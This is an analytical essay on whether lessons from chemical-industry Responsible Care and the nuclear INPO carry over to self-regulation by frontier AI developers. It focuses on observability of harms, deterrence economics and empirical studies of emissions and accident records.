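# Observability of harms as a limit on applying chemical and nuclear self-regulation lessons to AI

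## Two industries that policed themselves, and the comparison with AI

Industry self-regulation means that companies in one industry jointly set rules for their own conduct, and sometimes enforce them. People often cite two American cases when arguing about how to govern artificial intelligence. The main US chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1989, and nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to inspect one another's plants. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now also write their own safety rules, and people who wonder whether those rules will hold look to the chemical and nuclear industries for evidence.

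How far the evidence from the chemical and nuclear industries applies to AI depends a good deal on observability, meaning how well and how soon a given party can detect a harm or danger. Instruments can measure a factory's chimney emissions, and nuclear plants log their faults. Determining what an AI model could help a malicious person do is much harder.

### Bhopal and Responsible Care

Companies rarely volunteer for rules unless something has alarmed them. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a much-cited study of Responsible Care, King and Lenox describe firms that band together because the public blames all of them for the failures of a few, which can lead to regulation of the whole industry.

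The chemical industry's scare came in December 1984, when toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed an estimated 3,000 to 16,000 people, according to von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*. A year later another Union Carbide plant leaked, this time in West Virginia, and American firms could no longer treat Bhopal as a foreign problem. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

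In the early 1980s, Dow Canada measured public opinion by distance from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow in particular, while those farther away judged it by the chemical industry as a whole. A company therefore got little credit for being well run.

The Canadian trade association developed Responsible Care first and made it compulsory for its members. Its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, followed in October 1989. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. Each had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered areas such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency planning.

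The chemical industry's codes prescribed activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. Members had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but could choose by how much, and King and Lenox point out that a scheme to save office paper could have met the requirement. Each company graded its own progress every year and submitted the grade with its chief executive's signature. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, at first only a hired consultant knew how any individual member was doing. The association could expel members that fell behind, but it expelled none during the 1990s.

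### Three Mile Island and INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a panel to investigate, and the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in response to the panel's recommendation (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). The operators understood that another accident anywhere could ruin all of them. Rees named *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the change that followed, after this shared risk.

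INPO sends inspectors into plants, grades the operators and puts peer pressure on them. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho quotes the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Camacho also reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join, so INPO may not keep its full membership.

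Scholars usually rate INPO as more successful than Responsible Care. Rees's publisher describes the "surprising success" of nuclear self-regulation, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, calls it unusually effective. Responsible Care has a much weaker reputation, mainly because King and Lenox found that its members cut their toxic releases no faster than comparable firms outside it. INPO sent inspectors to plants and could report their findings to the NRC. By the time King and Lenox wrote, it had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

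The ranking is probably right, but it rests on two different kinds of evidence. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members. All the nuclear utilities belong to INPO, so anyone judging it has to compare the industry before and after 1979. But the regulator, the insurers and the operators' own fear of another accident were also pushing the industry to improve, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

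### What AI developers have promised

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, which sets out how they will test their models for severe risks and respond to the results. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

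The frameworks are built around capability thresholds. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, and a threshold is the level of that capability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice (someone with only basic technical training) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI says it will not release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, which includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI requires safeguards during development. Besides biological weapons, the frameworks most often cover cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

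The promises vary. METR counted capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Governments have also begun to rely on these frameworks. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

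Strictly speaking, a framework that one company writes for itself is not industry self-regulation, because no other company is involved. The collective part is smaller and consists of the Seoul pledge and bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, through which developers coordinate on safety practices. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) treats the commitments and the coordinating bodies together as self-regulation, which seems fair, though little of it is collective. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more critical, arguing that developers define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results, and that they answer to no forum that could make them justify a decision. By that description, they are more like the chemical companies of 1989, which graded themselves once a year, than the nuclear operators.

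Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from the two industries. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are hopeful. They study nuclear power and aviation, where industry consortia have been key to improving safety, and address recommendations to the Frontier Model Forum among others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the Forum as a possible early version of an INPO for AI, with "a very long way to go". Von Knebel thinks AI standards could start weak and tighten later, since the chemical association introduced outside audits in the early 2000s. RAND, the American research institute, examined seven cases for lessons on securing frontier AI, including nuclear and chemical security rules, and doubts that self-regulation will be adequate under competitive pressure.

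### The observability objection

All of these comparisons face the same objection. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. Self-regulation restrains a company only if someone who can reward or punish that company can tell how well it is behaving.
2. In the chemical and nuclear industries someone could tell, because instruments measured emissions and plants recorded their faults and accidents.
3. The danger in frontier AI lies largely in what a model could do, and developers may fail to foresee this, disagree about it or conceal it.
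4. So the chemical and nuclear record is a poor guide to whether AI developers can regulate themselves.

There is some truth to this, but "observe" is ambiguous. A person might observe harm already done, dangerous conditions that have not yet hurt anyone, or compliance with procedures. The examples below are illustrative.

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Toxic gas reaching a town | Radiation escaping from a plant | A cyberattack that relied on a model |
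| Dangerous conditions | A corroded storage tank | A faulty cooling valve | A model able to help a novice make a pathogen |
| Compliance with procedures | A written emergency plan | Operators following the manual | Tests run at the promised times |

Seeing one of these does not mean seeing the others. Nash explains that when the chemical association introduced optional reviews of its members in 1994, reviewers checked that a company had a documented plan for transport accidents but did not assess whether the plan would work. Chemical distributors later offered a stricter inspection, in which inspectors described how workers at a site actually unloaded the trucks. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without knowing whether those tests would have caught the danger.

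How much harm can be observed also depends on who is looking. The company normally sees the most. Its peers know what to look for, but they are competitors and may not get access. A regulator can have the legal power to demand records but lack the expertise to understand them. The public sees accidents and whatever information somebody publishes. For the chemical industry, that information came to include the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a US register in which industrial plants report their yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals.

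Premise 2 seems to overstate how much outsiders could see of the older industries. Emissions could be measured, but hazards inside the plants were harder for outsiders to observe. Surveys commissioned by the chemical association in the 1980s suggested that people distrusted the industry because firms seldom told them about nearby hazards or emergency plans.

Premise 3 also needs some care. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expect buyers of AI systems to know little about how safe those systems are, and they compare this with aviation software, which customers cannot evaluate directly either. People still fly, and public ignorance is normal for a complicated technology. It need not be a decisive problem if some competent party can judge safety on the public's behalf. The objection therefore holds only if peers and regulators are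 also badly placed to judge, or if the developers themselves do not know what they have built.

### Copying an institution and drawing a caution

The wider literature on nuclear history and AI contains a similar dispute. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by problem: the early control of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Only the domestic group deals directly with plant safety. It is fairly new, and Hatz finds it quite optimistic.

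The common objections in the review are that AI is software and hard to monitor, that it has many uses while a weapon has one, that private companies lead its development, that it changes very fast, and that countries do not agree on its risks as they did after Hiroshima. Critics have mostly raised these against comparisons with nuclear weapons or with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear material. The difficulty of monitoring software also applies to the comparison with INPO, but not all of the other objections do. The leading role of private companies, for example, counts against a comparison with the Manhattan Project but somewhat in favour of one with electric utilities.

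One response to that difficulty is to monitor the physical resources that AI requires. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that a trained model is intangible but argues that training is not, because it takes hugely expensive equipment and, if trends continue, about five gigawatts of power for the largest runs by 2030. Hatz cites similar work which argues that inspectors could verify an AI treaty by concentrating on chips. This approach is a good way for an inspector to find out whether somebody is training a large model, but a weak way to find out what the model can do.

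Hatz replies that an analogy between nuclear technology and AI can be useful even where the two differ. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and offers warnings. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed, and one work in the review blames the Soviet belief that it would cement American dominance. A reader can apply that warning to AI without believing that AI resembles nuclear technology. Hatz also counts it as a lesson if a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI because of some difference between them. The review acknowledges that its evidence is limited, because nobody can rerun history with a change.

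Copying a self-regulatory institution requires more similarity between industries than drawing a caution from it does. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered an equivalent of INPO for offshore drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission found parallels, such as an industry reputation that depends on the worst performers, but also a complication, since only 26 utilities owned all the American nuclear sites. The commission's co-chairman wanted any new body to supplement strong federal regulation. Anyone copying an institution has to examine such conditions, because it may have worked thanks to some that are missing elsewhere.

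Applying a warning from another industry to AI requires less similarity between the two than copying a model does. If Responsible Care disappointed because companies graded themselves and laggards could hide, the warning applies to any industry where both are true. Poor observability of harms would make that warning stronger for AI. It also weakens the case for copying INPO, whose inspectors could walk into a plant and recognise a dangerous condition. Anyone who proposes an INPO for AI has to explain what its inspectors would look at.

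## Why self-regulation needs outsiders who can see what companies do

The observability objection begins with a claim about incentives. Suppose a chemical firm and its competitors promise to inspect their storage tanks every month. The firm then either pays for the inspections or skips them, and its choice leaves a signal, such as a maintenance log or a leak. Somebody reads that signal and judges the firm. A customer, a regulator or a fellow member of the trade association then rewards or punishes the firm based on that judgement.

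Most of the trouble with self-regulation comes from outsiders' difficulty in seeing which companies are careful. A chemical company that skips a tank inspection saves money immediately, and the tank will probably hold for years anyway. If outsiders cannot tell that company from one that inspects its tanks, they will praise or blame both equally, and neither will improve its reputation by being careful.

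Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, distinguishes how well a company performs from whether it performs better than its competitors, and outsiders need to know both. Activists who know neither may attack a company just because it is large and visible. A clean company can publish its own figures, but outsiders have trouble using them without figures from its competitors, and publication may just give activists more to criticise.

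### Who joins, and what they do once inside

A weak signal causes two problems for a self-regulation scheme. Adverse selection means that poor performers join to hide among good ones. Moral hazard means that members neglect their commitments because neglect is hard to detect or goes unpunished. Moral hazard can arise even if every member joined sincerely. For example, a firm might join intending to inspect its tanks, discover that nobody checks, and cut the inspection budget in a bad year.

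King and Lenox compare the situation to what economists call a market for lemons. Buyers of used cars cannot tell the good ones from the bad, so they offer an average price, and people with good cars stop selling. Similarly, if the public gives every member of a scheme the same middling credit, a careful member gets nothing extra for being careful.

The obvious remedy is to expel members that break the rules. Lenox describes a comparison of four trade association schemes, covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the schemes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The schemes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling rule-breakers. Lenox only speculates that the expulsions explain the difference, and four schemes are too few to settle it. But the explanation makes sense, since a firm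 has little reason to join a scheme that inspects its members if it expects to fail.

Expulsion does nothing about free riders, the companies that stay outside and benefit anyway when the industry's reputation improves.

### The smoke screen

King and Lenox argue that a badly monitored scheme can be harmful as well as useless, because it can act as a "smoke screen". Without a shared code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, which would help outsiders work out which ones were serious. Signing the same code makes the companies look alike, so outsiders lose that help.

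Membership also helps protect a company after an accident, because the company can cite the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. This protection is most valuable to the companies most likely to have an accident, so membership attracts riskier companies. Members of a scheme like Responsible Care are also mainly protecting a shared reputation, so their association can serve them by improving the public's opinion of the industry without reducing pollution.

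The smoke screen works only while outsiders cannot judge individual members. King and Lenox therefore suggest that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions administered by "informed outsiders", who can investigate each company's performance and will judge it without bias or a motive to hurt a competitor. A government regulator or an independent certifier could fill the role. As an example of independence, King and Lenox cite the film industry, whose trade association leaves film ratings to a separate board. They also mention journalists and campaign groups, who can publish a company's record and leave the punishment to public anger or to regulators.

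King and Lenox offer this as a hypothesis, which they reached largely by comparing Responsible Care with INPO. The reasoning behind it is stronger than the evidence for it. The comparison cannot show that informed outsiders made the difference, because the two schemes also differed in other ways, including the number of companies and the strength of competition.

### Shame, norms and good practice

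Other scholars think formal penalties matter less than this, because an association can shame its laggards, spread new norms and pass on good practice. King and Lenox set out the case for each of these before testing it.

The chemical association preferred to shame firms into improving, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It held thousands of meetings and forums a year, where leading firms could find lagging ones and press them to improve. Revealing a firm's poor record embarrasses it even if only chief executives in a closed meeting hear about it.

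Norms, by contrast, change what managers want. The Responsible Care codes extended a company's responsibility beyond its plants to the whole life of its products, and a manager who sincerely accepts that responsibility needs less watching. Good practices also spread because they are useful. The association ran workshops on what had worked, and a firm that learns to waste less of an expensive solvent will probably do so whether or not anyone is checking.

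Shaming depends on observability as much as fining does, because chief executives can embarrass a colleague only if they know that colleague's record. Norms and good practice can influence a company that nobody is watching, and this is the best reply to King and Lenox. Simpson and colleagues rely partly on a similar idea when they argue that voluntary initiatives can draw on the expertise of frontier AI firms. But good practice spreads by itself only where it also benefits the company, and companies that joined a scheme to hide behind it are the least likely to absorb its values. When safety costs money and brings a company no private benefit, the company needs some other incentive.

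### How large the penalty has to be

A little algebra shows how much deterrence depends on the signal. Let c be what a company saves in a year by neglecting its commitments, and S what a sanction would cost it. Let p1 be the chance that a neglectful company is sanctioned that year, and p0 the chance that a careful one is. The chance p0 is above zero because careful companies also have accidents and inspectors make mistakes.

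A careful company gives up c and on average loses a further p0 × S. A neglectful one loses p1 × S on average. If the company cares only about its average costs, it will be careful when c + p0 × S is no greater than p1 × S, which rearranges to:

(p1 − p0) × S ≥ c

The gap between p1 and p0 measures how much the company's own conduct changes its chance of punishment. These illustrative cases show what happens as the gap shrinks:

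| Signal | p1 | p0 | Smallest S that deters | If neglect saves $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and clear | 0.5 | 0.05 | about 2.2 × c | $22 million |
| Frequent, but often blames careful companies | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 × c | $50 million |
| A rare accident | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1,100 × c | $11 billion |

When the signal of neglect is frequent and clear, a fine of a little over twice what a company saves through neglect is enough to deter it. If only a rare accident triggers the fine, the fine has to be about 500 times larger. A neglectful company is ten times as likely as a careful one to have the accident, but both chances are so small that this ratio does not help much.

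The middle row shows that punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, derive a version of the condition that treats the two kinds of error separately. In their version, an enforcer examines a company with probability p, wrongly clears a neglectful company with probability a, and wrongly condemns a careful one with probability b. Then p1 is p(1 − a), p0 is pb, and the gap is p(1 − a − b), so an equal increase in either error narrows the gap by the same amount. Starting from the top row, where p is 0.5, a is zero and b is 0.1, adding 0.5 to either error raises the necessary fine to five times the saving.

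Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested this in laboratory experiments. Participants chose whether to steal from one another under varying chances of wrongful punishment and wrongful acquittal. Both errors made theft more common, and wrongful punishment had the stronger effect. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to ordinary risk aversion, which the simple condition leaves out. Individuals stealing from each other in a laboratory differ greatly from companies deciding on safety budgets, but the experiments support the basic logic.

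However, imprecise inspections can also make companies more careful. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a company that can choose exactly how careful to be may do more than the standard requires, to reduce the risk that an inspector's measurement error puts it in violation.

### When the company cannot pay

The company may also be unable to pay the $11 billion fine in the table. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses companies that cannot fully pay what a court orders. A company with $100 million in assets can lose only $100 million, so a liability of several billion is no worse for it than one of $100 million. In Shavell's example, this limit on losses leads an electric utility to build a nuclear plant, even though an accident could cost billions, and then to spend too little on safety.

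In the table's rare-accident case, neglect would cost a company with $2 billion in assets an average of $1.8 million more a year (0.0009 × $2 billion) but save it $10 million, so the company would choose neglect. The government could threaten managers with prison, a penalty that does not depend on the company's assets, but a trade association cannot.

Insurance can help, because an insurer that sees how careful a company is can set its premium accordingly. In Shavell's model, a company that buys full cover from such an insurer takes the right amount of care. If the insurer cannot see how careful the company is, cover can make the company less careful. For example, a utility whose insurer cannot tell how well it trains its operators has less reason to train them than it would without insurance. Insurance therefore still requires someone to observe the company's care, in this case the insurer.

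How far this applies to AI depends on the developer and the disaster. In December 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. It concluded that a liability of that size was extremely unlikely to exhaust the resources of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but could plausibly bankrupt many AI startups. Anthropic and OpenAI were possible exceptions because they might be able to raise the money from investors, unless the disaster had scared them away. A catastrophe could also cost far more than $20 billion.

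### Punishing the danger before the accident

The fine needed for deterrence is smaller if somebody can punish a dangerous condition before it causes harm. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. If the state acts only after a rupture, it has to fine the owner $10 million. If it can reliably detect the substandard tank, it can fine the owner $1 million for using it. That equals the expected harm, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay it.

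This approach works only for what inspectors can see. In another of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, the damage from a factory's pollution depends on whether the factory has a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases, and on how well workers maintain it. An inspector can easily confirm that the scrubber exists but may not be able to tell how well it is maintained. If the factory can avoid punishment just by owning a scrubber, it has too little reason to maintain it. Making the factory pay for all the damage it causes, whatever the reason, would solve this problem, but only if the factory could afford to pay.

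Punishing harm therefore covers all neglect, even the invisible kinds, but the regulator may have to demand more than the company owns. If the regulator punishes dangerous conditions instead, it can set a fine the company can afford, but it will miss whatever inspectors cannot detect. So it matters a great deal for AI whether anyone can recognise a dangerous capability before somebody uses it.

### How little a clean record proves

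A company that has never had an accident will naturally cite that as evidence of its care. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) responds to a similar claim by surgeons, who reported new kinds of operation with no deaths or no complications. It recommends the rule of three. Under this rule, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30.

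The rule gives the highest accident probability at which a clean record would not be surprising. If each trial has probability p of an accident, the chance of no accidents in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p very close to 3/n when n is large. After 100 accident-free years of operation, such as ten plants running for ten years each, the true accident rate could still be as high as 3% per plant per year.

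By this rule, it would take about 3,000 accident-free years to rule out the neglectful company's accident rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. Over a decade, a neglectful company has a 99% chance of a clean record and a careful one 99.9%, so the record hardly distinguishes them. A hundred companies could together accumulate 3,000 years in three decades, but their pooled record would give only the average accident rate, without identifying the neglectful companies.

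The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule is pessimistic and that combining several such figures compounds the pessimism. The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, so a plant's history is less useful for estimating its risk after it replaces its equipment or crew.

### Seeing is not enough

Deterrence requires observability, because no fine is large enough if p1 and p0 are equal. It also requires a large enough penalty, S. A trade association might know which member is neglecting its tanks but have little to threaten it with. Expulsion deters only companies that value their membership. According to Lenox, competition law in the United States limits the penalties that companies can impose on one another, and a member that dislikes its penalty can resign.

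Nuclear operators faced a larger S because the regulator backed INPO and could shut down a plant. King and Lenox, following Rees, call the regulator in this role the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

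## What emissions and accident records revealed about Responsible Care

Responsible Care had no regulator behind it in this way. But from the late 1980s, outsiders could see part of what its members were doing, because the law required factories to report their toxic releases. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster. The first figures cover 1987, two years before the chemical association adopted Responsible Care, so there is better evidence about whether the programme worked than there is for most self-regulation schemes.

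### How a release becomes a number

A plant must report to the TRI if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees and handles enough of a listed chemical. In the years that researchers have studied most, the threshold was 25,000 pounds a year for making or processing a chemical and 10,000 pounds a year for using it in other ways. The plant files a form for each chemical, stating how much it released into air, water and land and how much it recycled or treated. Forms for one calendar year are due by 1 July of the next, according to *Basics of TRI Reporting*, a guide from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency publishes preliminary figures for each plant that same month.

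Pounds alone are a poor measure of harm. The register covers both phosgene, which armies have used as a chemical weapon, and methanol. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the thresholds that the EPA had set for reporting accidental spills. The threshold for arsenic is one pound and the threshold for isopropyl alcohol, a fairly harmless solvent, is 5,000 pounds. A chemical's weight is one divided by its threshold, so arsenic has a weight of 1 and isopropyl alcohol a weight of 0.0002. A plant's emissions for the year are then:

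E = Σ (w × e)

Here e is the number of pounds of a chemical the plant released, w is the weight assigned to that chemical, and Σ means adding up the results for all the chemicals.

A big plant will usually release more than a small one, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated, for each narrow sector of the industry and each year, how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. They scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. Two invented plants show how this works:

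| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Isopropyl alcohol released | 50,000 lb | 5,000 lb |
| Arsenic released | none | 40 lb |
| Weighted emissions (E) | 10 | 41 |
| Normal for its size and sector | 6 | 50 |
| Difference | +4 | −9 |

Plant B releases about a tenth as many pounds as Plant A, but its weighted emissions are four times as high because of the arsenic. It still counts as the better performer, since it emits less than other plants of its kind. King and Lenox put these differences on a common scale to compare plants in different sectors, then averaged them to give each company a score.

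This score compares a company only with its competitors. If every plant in a sector halved its emissions, the average score would stay the same, so King and Lenox also tracked each company's total weighted emissions.

### Whether members cleaned up faster

King and Lenox studied data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of those companies were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. Members tended to work in the more polluting parts of the industry, and their plants emitted more than others of the same size and sector. This looks like adverse selection, although companies with well-known names, which had the most reputation to lose, were also more likely to join.

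From 1990, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' scores, by 0.045 points a year. That gap is small compared with the standard deviation of yearly changes in a company's score, which was about 0.4. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test is weak because it relies on companies that joined or left the programme during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are cautious about saying that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, but they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

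Over the same decade, the industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half, an accurate figure that on its own would have made Responsible Care look successful. But after 1990 only companies outside the programme improved faster than before, while members continued to improve at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning public attention towards companies that had not joined.

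An obvious weakness of the study is that companies chose whether to join. If companies that struggled to cut pollution joined to deflect criticism, members would look bad even if the programme was helping them. A useless programme would also look effective if companies already about to cut pollution joined for the credit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this. They looked for factors that would push a company into Responsible Care without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow may find it worthwhile to join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They also used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since such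 a company had probably joined for the lobbying.

Their sample covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with a statistically equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of reductions. The estimated increase in pollution intensity, which adjusts for plant size, was 15.1%.

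Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found a milder result in a smaller sample of 2,735 plants. The average effect on pollution intensity was statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7–9%. Without the correction for which companies joined, membership was associated with an increase of about 20%, so much of the raw difference seems to have come from dirtier companies signing up.

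The size of the harm is therefore uncertain. The method in both papers also assumes that what a company learns about cutting pollution at one plant does not make it much cheaper to cut pollution at another. That assumption is slightly awkward for a programme meant to spread good practice, although the working paper's statistical tests found no sign of a problem. None of the estimates shows that the programme made members cut pollution appreciably faster, and even the most favourable end of the working paper's interval is a reduction of only 2%.

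The working paper also provides weak evidence that peer pressure influenced some of the laggards, since the programme's effect was better at plants that had been dirty than at plants that had been clean. But only about 1% of the observations of member plants showed a statistically significant reduction that the researchers could attribute to Responsible Care.

### Accidents at member plants

Responsible Care also had a code on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks. The evidence is more favourable to the programme on process safety than on pollution.

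Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which employers had to report to the federal workplace safety agency. Their slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, list 304 such accidents. In the raw figures, Responsible Care members had accidents in 1.59% of plant-years (one plant operating for one year), compared with 1.12% for non-members.

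Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again needed a reason for joining that was unrelated to the outcome, which here was accidents. They used the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which the law already required it to cut. A company with a high share could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost, so it was more likely to join. They argue that the share should not affect accidents directly, because the equipment that removes these pollutants from waste gases does little to stop a worker falling or a vessel building up too much pressure.

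With this correction, membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. The slides set out the predicted yearly accident rates at member plants:

| | Without Responsible Care | With Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31% | 1.32% |
| Process-safety accidents and those related to the codes | 6.70% | 0.95% |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10% | 0.50% |

There are reasons to doubt these numbers. Process-safety and code-related accidents are a subset of all accidents, so they cannot be more frequent than all accidents, yet the predicted rate without the programme is 6.70% for the subset and 4.31% for all accidents. At least one of these estimates must be well off. Both reductions were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and the reduction in fatal accidents was not significant even at that level. The 69.3% figure can also be right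 only if, without Responsible Care, members would have had accidents at nearly four times the rate of non-members.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used matching, which compares member plants with non-member plants that have similar recorded characteristics. With this method, they estimated that membership prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members' actual rate was 1.59%, so this is a reduction of about 29%. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, so the smaller estimate is not necessarily the right one. Even the smaller reduction would be worth having, since Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value the savings at $180 million a year. Responsible Care probably did prevent some accidents, but anyone who quotes the 69% estimate should also quote the smaller one.

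### Bringing in outside certifiers

By the late 1990s, industry leaders were publicly admitting that Responsible Care had disappointed. The association moved towards outside certification in the early 2000s and made it compulsory for every member in 2005, sixteen years after adopting the programme.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether certification made plants safer. Using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, they compared the change in accidents after 2005 at member facilities with the change at non-member facilities. This comparison would remove any decline common to both groups, such as one caused by better equipment. They found no statistically significant effect on either the probability or the severity of accidents. An earlier version of the study, *Third Party Certification and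 Self-Regulation*, found the same with 1,460 facilities.

This finding is disappointing for anyone who expects independent auditors to fix a weak scheme. It does not prove that certification was useless, because accidents are rare and a modest improvement could easily go undetected in a sample of this size. The finding is also compatible with the accident study, since certification could add little if members had already made the easy safety improvements in the 1990s. The certifiers may also have looked at the wrong things, as the association's earlier reviewers had when they checked that a company had an emergency plan but not whether it would work.

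### Why accidents might fall when emissions did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to what each kind of improvement costs a company and what the company gains from it. A plant can often become safer through better management, without buying much equipment, and its workers have good reason to cooperate. Fewer accidents also reduce insurance costs and liability. Cutting emissions tends to require capital to redesign a process or install equipment to treat the waste. Regulators did not restrict several of the chemicals on the register, so a company might gain nothing by releasing less of them.

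On this account, Responsible Care worked mainly as a reminder. Signing the yearly report and pressure from other executives might sway a chief executive who had simply neglected safety, but probably not one who had calculated that a new scrubber would lose money.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it against the alternatives. One is that the accident estimates are too fragile to need explaining. Another is that accident records are more reliable than emissions records, because a death at work is hard to hide or redefine, while a plant estimates its own emissions and has some freedom in how it does so. King and Lenox raise the possibility that members reported their releases more carefully than other companies and so looked dirtier than they were. If joining the programme made a company report more fully, its recorded pollution could rise while its actual pollution fell.

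The two records also capture different dangers. The working paper on pollution used the EPA's toxicity weights, which reflect only the effects of long-term exposure on human health. A plant could therefore become much less likely to poison its neighbours in a sudden release without any change in its weighted emissions.

### Everyday injuries as a guide to disasters

Major accidents are rare, so safety managers would like to track something more frequent, and workplace injuries are an obvious candidate. If the habits that prevent cut hands and falls also prevent explosions, a plant's injury rate could give early warning of a disaster.

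*Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) matched the injury and illness records of 1,086 American facilities with the same facilities' reports of chemical accidents between 1996 and 2000. The accident reports came from a federal programme for sites that store large amounts of toxic or flammable substances. Of the programme's 15,219 sites, only one in 900 reported a fatal chemical accident over the period. About one in 50 reported any accident that caused a death, an evacuation, an order to shelter indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage.

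Facilities that had suffered one of these serious accidents had injury rates 24% lower than the rest, largely because the comparison mixed very different workplaces. Petrochemical plants can explode, but they injure fewer workers than poultry processors, which keep few dangerous chemicals.

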